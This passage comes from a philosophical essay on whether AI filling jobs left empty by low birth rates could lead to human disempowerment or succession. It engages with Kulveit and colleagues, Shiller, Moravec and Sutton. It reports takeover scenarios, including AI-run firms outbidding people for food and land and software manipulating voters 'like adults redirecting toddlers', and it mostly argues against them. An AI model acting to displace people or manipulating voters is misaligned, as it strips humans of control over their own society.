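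|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller humanity in charge | Fewer than now | People | Low birth rates and useful machines |
| Comfort without influence | Any number | AI systems or a few owners | Institutions that no longer need most people |
| No people | None | AI systems | Births that never recover, or people losing the means to live |

Japan is aiming for something like the first outcome. A country of 50 million people with good robots could be rich, pleasant and democratic. Machines would do most of the jobs, but people would still choose the government and decide what the machines were for. Whether that counts as succession depends on how much doing the jobs matters compared with making the decisions.

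Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people live comfortably but have no influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever but have become marginal in the countries around them. People might be richer than they are today but unable to change their society's direction. This could also happen without a shrinking population. Low birth rates would only make the first steps easier, because few people object to a machine filling a vacant job.

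Low birth rates alone would take a very long time to cause extinction. If the world's population fell by 1% a year from 8 billion, more than 50 million people would still be alive after 500 years. That leaves a lot of time for births to recover.

AI could take humanity's place faster if people lost access to what they need. In the extreme case Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and entertainment might be almost free while food became unaffordable. They cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50%, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050 in most of the cases he imagined. His estimate is a personal judgement, and nothing in the Japanese or Korean evidence points to such a date.

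### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticised accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out how societies react. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe people sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks past technologies developed differently, because people interpreted them, organised for and against them, and adopted them at different speeds in different countries. Fear of advanced AI might therefore cause a political upheaval before the AI itself could.

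This is a strong objection to treating the process as inevitable. Hyundai's workers have already resisted, striking partly over robots that had not yet entered their factory.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition to overcome much of it. A firm that keeps people in jobs machines do better may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Jedlička's critique mainly widens the range of possible futures. It doesn't refute the argument about competition, since some of the social mechanisms he lists, such as lock-in, could help the machines spread.

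Vacancies also make resistance less likely. Hyundai's union could strike because its members held the jobs, but a lorry route without a driver or a retired town clerk's post has no worker to strike or object. If conflict is what usually slows a technology down, machines that fill empty posts may spread furthest before anyone organises against them.

By the time people objected, they might lack the skills and staff to take the work back. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments distracted by visible crises would let that capacity decay. In the paper's simulation, it passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with some safeguards. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real governments, so they can't be used to estimate how much time a country would have.

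In Jones's model, a government can also act too late. If it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the policy that is best for each generation leads to a vanishing population, because an extra child would add too few new ideas. The threshold depends on his chosen numbers and on the assumption that people do the research, but the example suggests that some remedies work only if governments adopt them early.

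People might also keep control simply because the law gives it to them. Voters can remove a government, and shareholders can replace a manager, whether human or machine. An AI system that runs a company has no vote and, under present law, can't own the shares.

Legal control gives people little power if they can't judge what they are approving. A minister who relies on AI to draft a bill, explain it and predict its effects still signs it, much like the caseworker who confirms her 500th recommendation. Ownership doesn't guarantee lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who pointed out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. In that case, though, power passed to other people. If a few owners keep control of AI, power stays with humans but becomes more concentrated. Most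 people lose influence whether those owners keep control or lose it to machines.

Some work may remain human because customers prefer it. Parents, for example, may always want a person to teach their children. Drago and Laine reply that somebody still has to pay the teacher, and a state that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

Their reply goes too far, since people with savings, pensions or shares could pay teachers themselves. Those teachers could pay hairdressers, who could pay musicians, even if machines did everything else better. Such an economy could last as long as its members could afford land, food and electricity. Human work would therefore depend on who owns those things. A preference for human teachers would protect people's jobs without giving them much say over anything else.

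### Are ageing democracies more exposed?

An ageing country has fewer workers who can pressure an employer or a government by stopping work. It also has fewer young people to recruit as soldiers and police officers, which makes automating those forces more attractive. Voters who depend on pensions and nursing care have good reason to support machines that provide them, and less reason to pay for trainees who would become useful in 20 years.

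On the other hand, ageing democracies already look after millions of people whose labour they don't need. Most older people in Japan don't work, yet they receive pensions, medical care and public care insurance. Forecasts for 2050 imply that about two in five Japanese adults will be 65 or older, and no government is likely to win an election by abandoning them. Many also have savings, directly or through pension funds, so they can share in the profits of automation. This is evidence against the idea that institutions serve only people who work.

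The example of pensioners isn't conclusive, because their claims still rest partly on work. They paid contributions for decades, and today's workers support the system because they expect to use it too. A generation that had never found jobs would have votes but little in savings and no record of contributions. The state would also need a way to tax the machines, which would be harder if the profits went to foreign AI companies.

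Ageing democracies therefore seem better protected than most countries against a sudden loss of income or rights, but more likely to hand over work to machines without much argument. The greater danger may come after today's pensioners have died, when the voters who replace them have fewer savings and have never done that work themselves.

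## Is filling an empty role morally different from pushing someone out?

Voters may hand work to machines with little argument because nobody seems to be harmed when a machine fills an empty job. Examining one small job is enough to test whether anyone is harmed.

Suppose two villages each have one clerk who keeps the register of residents. In one, the clerk retires at 65. The village offers the post at a good wage for a year, but nobody applies, so it installs an AI agent. In the other, the mayor dismisses a clerk of 45 to install the same agent. Residents of both villages get the same service, but only the mayor who dismissed the clerk seems to owe anyone an explanation.

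The dismissed clerk relied on her job, and a particular person took it away. She loses her wages and the plans she built on them, such as a mortgage or her children's schooling. The retired clerk gave up his post willingly and nobody else wanted it, so if a wrong needs a victim, the village did nothing wrong by filling it.

### Changing one detail at a time

A clerk dismissed to make way for a machine loses her income as well as her post, so her case differs from filling an empty post in more than one way. Suppose her village offers her full pay until she is 65 and she gladly accepts. The machine has still taken an occupied post, but she has little to complain about. Now suppose another clerk retires and the village gives the work to a machine without advertising the post, although a 24-year-old living nearby would have applied. The post was empty, but the 24-year-old lost a chance at it.

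| What happens | Was the post empty? | Who can complain? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk retires and nobody takes a fair offer | Yes | Nobody obvious |
| The mayor dismisses the clerk | No | The clerk |
| The clerk gladly leaves early on full pay | No | Nobody obvious |
| The clerk retires and the village never advertises | Yes | The person who would have applied |

The moral difference depends on whether someone with a claim to the role loses it against their will. An empty role often indicates that nobody does, but doesn't prove it.

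Suppose every municipality in one country replaces its clerks with machines only as they retire, while every municipality in another dismisses its clerks and replaces them all at once. Forty years later, neither country has any human clerks. Only the second country has a history of injustice, but a child born afterwards grows up with the same machines at the counter in both. If there is anything bad about a country without human clerks, it is equally bad whether the machines filled empty roles or pushed people out.

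### What successionists actually argue

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take over humanity's roles permanently. A successionist could argue from the retired clerk's village that filling a role nobody holds or wants wrongs no one, and that if birth rates stay low, nearly every role could eventually become empty in this way. AI could then take over nearly everything without wronging anyone.

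The best-known successionists rely mainly on other arguments. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller based his case on how good the successors' lives would be. He assumed that engineers will one day be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and to leave out cruelty, disease and ageing. Under his Future Beneficence Principle, people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller argued that land, energy and raw materials are limited and that artificial beings could live better lives on them than humans do, so once such beings are possible, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

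Shiller ruled out force and suicide. Humanity would end through "generational replacement", or by each generation being much smaller than the one before. Generations are also shrinking in South Korea, where the fertility rate is 0.8, but Shiller proposes this only as a humane way to make the change. He wants the change for the sake of the successors' happiness, and that reason would apply even if there were plenty of human workers.

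Shiller's argument therefore does not support the substitutions now under way. Nobody has shown that a program that updates addresses, or a sensor under a nursing home mattress, has any well-being. If machines without experiences took over every role and humanity died out, that would be a catastrophe under his principle, even if every role had been vacant when a machine filled it. He also invited sceptics to treat his paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

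Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described his view in *Mind Children* (1988) and updated it in *Robot* (1999). He expected machines to "learn our skills, and share our goals and values", and regarded them as humanity's children. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that robots "will displace humans from essential roles" and might soon displace them from existence. This didn't alarm him much, because he saw it as parents making way for their children. He thought people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

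Moravec came closer to an argument from vacancy when discussing pensions. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec by Dike Blair*, he began with the shortage of workers to support America's retired people. He wanted to fill the gap by taxing companies, then extend pensions to younger and younger people as automation pushed them out of work, until the retirement age reached birth. His essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes the result as a long, comfortable retirement for the whole "original-model human race". But only the beginning of this plan depends on missing workers. Machines would have put most of the pensioners out of work, so the pension would compensate them for displacement.

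Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), thinks succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last step is less certain than he suggested, since the most intelligent people don't generally run countries today. Even if all four steps are right, they show that succession will happen but not that it would be good.

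Sutton suggested that people could take pride in handing the future to machines. He described designed minds as the latest of four great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and said people could choose to see them as offspring. Patel replied that kinship doesn't guarantee a good successor, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them. Sutton also warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". This conflicts with the argument from vacancy, which treats having held a role as a reason not to lose it. If coming first gives people no claim, it hardly matters whether a machine takes an empty post or an occupied one.

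In a 2025 speech in Shanghai, Sutton called the fear of AI exaggerated and blamed organisations and people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some people may well benefit from that fear, and others benefit from confidence in AI, but knowing who benefits doesn't help to decide whether succession would wrong anyone.

Successionists can still answer the charge that their plans are cruel by pointing to vacancies. Shiller's proposal would be far harder to defend if it required firing and evicting people. How well this answer works depends partly on who might object to machines filling the vacancies.

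### Vacancies that somebody created

Calling a post vacant can hide a decision to get rid of it. An employer can empty a post by offering too little pay, and a government can do the same in care homes by holding down the fees it pays them. A village could wait for its clerk to retire because dismissing him would look bad.

A defender can reply that such cases are disguised displacement, and that questions about advertising, pay and applicants are meant for identifying them. This reply works for the village that planned ahead. It works less well when a ministry set the fees years earlier to save money and gave no thought to machines. The ministry didn't intend to replace anyone, but it could foresee that people would leave, so it is at least partly responsible for the empty posts. But no village has a duty to keep a human clerk at any price. If the only willing applicant wants three times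 the usual salary, the village can reasonably spend the money on its school instead.

Low birth rates raise a similar problem on a larger scale. South Koreans have far fewer children than they consider ideal. If housing costs and working hours account for much of that gap, many future vacancies will exist because people could not have the families they wanted. Filling these jobs with machines wrongs nobody. But a government may be wronging the would-be parents if it treats the vacancies as the result of free choice and so does nothing about housing or working hours.

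### People who wanted the job

The 24-year-old in the village had a claim to be considered for the clerk's post, but no right to get it, because a better candidate might have applied. She loses little if one village doesn't advertise, since she can apply in the next one. But if every office in the region gives its junior work to software, she has nowhere to start, even though each employer can truthfully say it dismissed nobody. Entry-level work in Korea follows this pattern, which is why checking that nobody was dismissed is a poor test of whether anyone lost out.

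No single employer has a duty to create work for beginners, just as carriage makers had no duty to keep building carriages. Young people's claim is mainly on their society. It asks them to study for years and then pay for other people's pensions, so it owes them a realistic way into work, whether in the old jobs or in new ones.

A nurse in Myanmar who would take an empty post in Japan may lose more than any Japanese person if a robot fills it. Many philosophers and nearly all governments think states may decide whom to admit, so excluding her may be permissible. Even so, the post is empty because the law keeps out people who want it, so the government can't claim that nobody wanted the job.

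### People who will never be born

In a shrinking country, most of the missing clerks are people who were never conceived. Machines that do their work don't take their place from them, because a person has to exist to lose something. If a village has 20 fewer children than it might have had, that doesn't leave 20 people shut out of jobs at the town hall.

A related puzzle, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, concerns people who will exist. If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child, and large policies change when people meet, move and have children. Suppose a woman born in Japan in 2090 finds that machines hold every role she would have liked. If Japan had kept those roles for people, her parents would probably never have met. As long as her life is worth living, she can't say that giving the roles to machines made her worse off, because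 she probably wouldn't be alive otherwise.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both argued that preventing possible people from being born is not what makes extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenged the assumption about merely possible people on which both arguments rest. Finneron-Burns and Frick's view seems more plausible, and if they are right, children who never exist have no claim to the clerk's post.

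The complaint of the woman born in 2090 is harder to dismiss. Shiller accepted that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small present gain, even if the people who suffer owe their existence to that decision. By the same reasoning, it could be wrong to leave her generation without influence. But Shiller also argued that anyone who accepts a duty not to make the future worse should accept a duty to make it better, and he used the second duty to justify replacing humans.

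We can accept his point about the climate without accepting his conclusion. Whoever lives in 2090 could have a claim to certain minimum conditions, such as enough to eat and a real say in how they are governed. We can check whether they have these without comparing their lives with never having been born. A government would wrong people by leaving them below this minimum, but it would have no duty to fill the planet with the happiest possible beings.

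### When every step is allowed

Suppose a country has 1,000 towns, each with one officer who decides welfare claims. It needs 100 practised officers to train new ones and investigate the AI system's mistakes. The first 900 towns can automate the job as their officers retire without causing serious problems. When the next town does the same for the same reasons, the country can no longer check its welfare system properly. It would be strange to blame that one town, which may not even know how many others had already automated.

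Even if no town wronged anyone by automating, the national government may have wronged claimants by failing to limit how many towns did so. Each town's permission to automate depended on enough others keeping their officers. In the same way, a villager may take an armful of firewood from a common forest as long as the forest can recover, which it may not if everyone takes one. The duty to set a limit falls on the national government because, in practice, only it can see the total and act on it.

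A single step can also be wrong when the overall outcome is acceptable. A mayor who dismisses one clerk without notice or compensation acts wrongly, even in a country where people will always hold most public offices. Preventing unfair dismissals and preventing succession therefore need different rules, since neither ensures the other. Employment law can protect the clerk, but keeping 100 trained welfare officers requires a limit on how many are replaced overall.

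In her recent paper *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. She notes that respecting a forest doesn't commit anyone to planting more forests, but it does commit them to replacing its trees as they die. Without replacements, a forest can disappear even if nobody fells a tree. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick argues, then letting it dwindle could destroy something valuable even if no individual had a complaint. The argument from vacancy assumes that nothing is wrong unless it has a victim, and people who accept Frick's view can reject that assumption.

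### What people hold together

Nobody has a right to sit on a particular jury, so a court that picks someone else wrongs no one. But citizens could still object if the court gradually filled every seat with machines, because they have a claim to a system in which people judge people. Other social roles may be similar. No individual is entitled to be the village clerk, but people as a group may be entitled to hold enough of the important posts to understand and direct their own society. That claim is easy to miss when considering one vacancy at a time, because one machine among a thousand officials wouldn't threaten people's ability to do so.

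Moravec argued that people can stay in charge without doing the work. In *The Age of Robots*, only humans can vote, and they use the vote to tax the machines. Laws built into the software keep robot companies obedient. His model was the rich Gulf states, where foreign workers did most of the labour and citizens lived comfortably.

His own essay gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology, and their superintelligent software would manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters who are that easy to manipulate would have little control. The Futurist (1999) reported that Moravec himself thought people might end up with the status of animals in a nature preserve, or of pets, which can live very well but have no say in who looks after them.

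Sutton raised a different doubt, telling Patel that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, so they have less to lose than they think. This describes individuals fairly well, but large groups have more influence. One voter hardly ever decides an election, yet voters together regularly remove governments. And officials who ignore the public today are still people, who grow old and need successors from that public.

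Roles also earn people respect. A retired clerk receives a pension and perhaps some respect for forty years of work. Someone given a pension from birth would have done nothing to earn it. Many people gain respect outside paid work, as parents, neighbours or volunteers, so they could still have it in a society without jobs. But machines could take over much of that too, and the Japanese care workers who have handed over lifting and night checks seem keen to keep the human contact for themselves.

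### Would the end of humanity wrong the living?

In his Berkeley lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how much people's lives depend on others living after them. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* explains that by "afterlife" he meant humanity's survival after one's own death. Suppose you knew you would live out your normal life, but everyone on Earth would die thirty days after you. Scheffler predicted "profound dismay". A scientist would have little reason to look for a cancer cure that might take fifty years. According to London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, he expected people to lose much of their joy in other things too.

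His other thought experiment comes closer to the Japanese and Korean situation. It borrows from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early or loses a job, but every role becomes empty when its last holder dies. If people would still find this terrible, vacancies alone can make a world go badly wrong. In *Death and the Afterlife*, the book based on the lectures, Scheffler argued that in some respects the existence of people not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

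Japan is nowhere near the end of humanity that Scheffler imagined. A smaller humanity can still run cancer laboratories and hold village festivals. Scheffler was also predicting how people would react, and they might adapt to a slow decline even if sudden news of it would horrify them. His argument gives people a reason to object to the complete end of humanity, but much less reason to object to a robot working in a warehouse.

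A successionist can reply that machines could carry on human projects. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer or keeps playing Bach, perhaps the scientist and the musician didn't work in vain. John Danaher argued in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could provide the collective afterlife that Scheffler thinks people need. But a cure for cancer is of no use without people to cure. Machines could continue only some projects, and only for people who accept machines as heirs.

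Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her view, humanity ends if machines replace people, even if the machines can do everything people did. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would count intelligent or moral successors as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns draws on a distinction made by Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who writes the music, but it can matter to human beings that some of the composers are human.

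This preference looks to Shiller like a bias in favour of one's own species, comparable to favouring one's own race or sex. That comparison seems too harsh, because a couple can hope for grandchildren without thinking that other people's grandchildren are worth less. Declining to create a being does not mistreat it, but the preference would become a prejudice if it led people to mistreat conscious machines that already existed.

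In her earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns used a narrower test based on contractualism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, only suffering, death and psychological trauma among people who exist count against extinction, not the loss of civilisation or of possible future people.

If she is right, a slow, painless end to humanity that nobody minded would wrong no one. This is the best philosophical support for the argument from vacancy. But such an end would wrong people if even some of them minded very much, and Scheffler gives good reasons to expect that many would. People who think humanity is valuable for its own sake would object even if nobody minded.

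### Who could consent?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can't meaningfully agree to something they have no power to refuse. His first premise, that nobody speaks for humanity, also implies that nobody can consent on its behalf.

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* describes something closer to real consent. Anyone who wants to become a machine without limits can do so by giving up their legal status as a human and leaving Earth, in return for a generous payment. Those who prefer to stay human have a decent alternative, because they keep their income and their vote. By contrast, the host of a Silicon Valley dinner announced a future for people who had not been asked. According to an account an AI researcher gave to Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*,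 he told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

Ordinary local democracy may be enough to decide whether an AI agent should take over the village clerk's post. The retiring clerk agrees only to his own departure, so that decision belongs to the residents. They would need to know what hiring a person would cost and what would happen if the software failed. The council could approve the agent for ten years at a time and keep one person in training, so that the next vote offers a real choice. Residents who prefer a human clerk might lose the vote, but they could try again at the next one.

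The more people a decision affects and the harder it is to reverse, the less a simple majority can settle it. A council can decide for its village because later councils can undo the decision, but no council or parliament could consent to the end of humanity, since even a 90% majority would have no right to stop the others from having children. Shiller accepted that people may have a right to choose natural children. But if even a small minority keeps using that right, the complete replacement he hoped for can't happen without force.

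Future generations can't be asked for their consent. Parents decide for young children but are expected to leave the most important decisions open until the child can choose. The nearest thing to consent from people born in 2090 is to leave them enough trained people, legal power and working institutions to decide which roles machines should keep.
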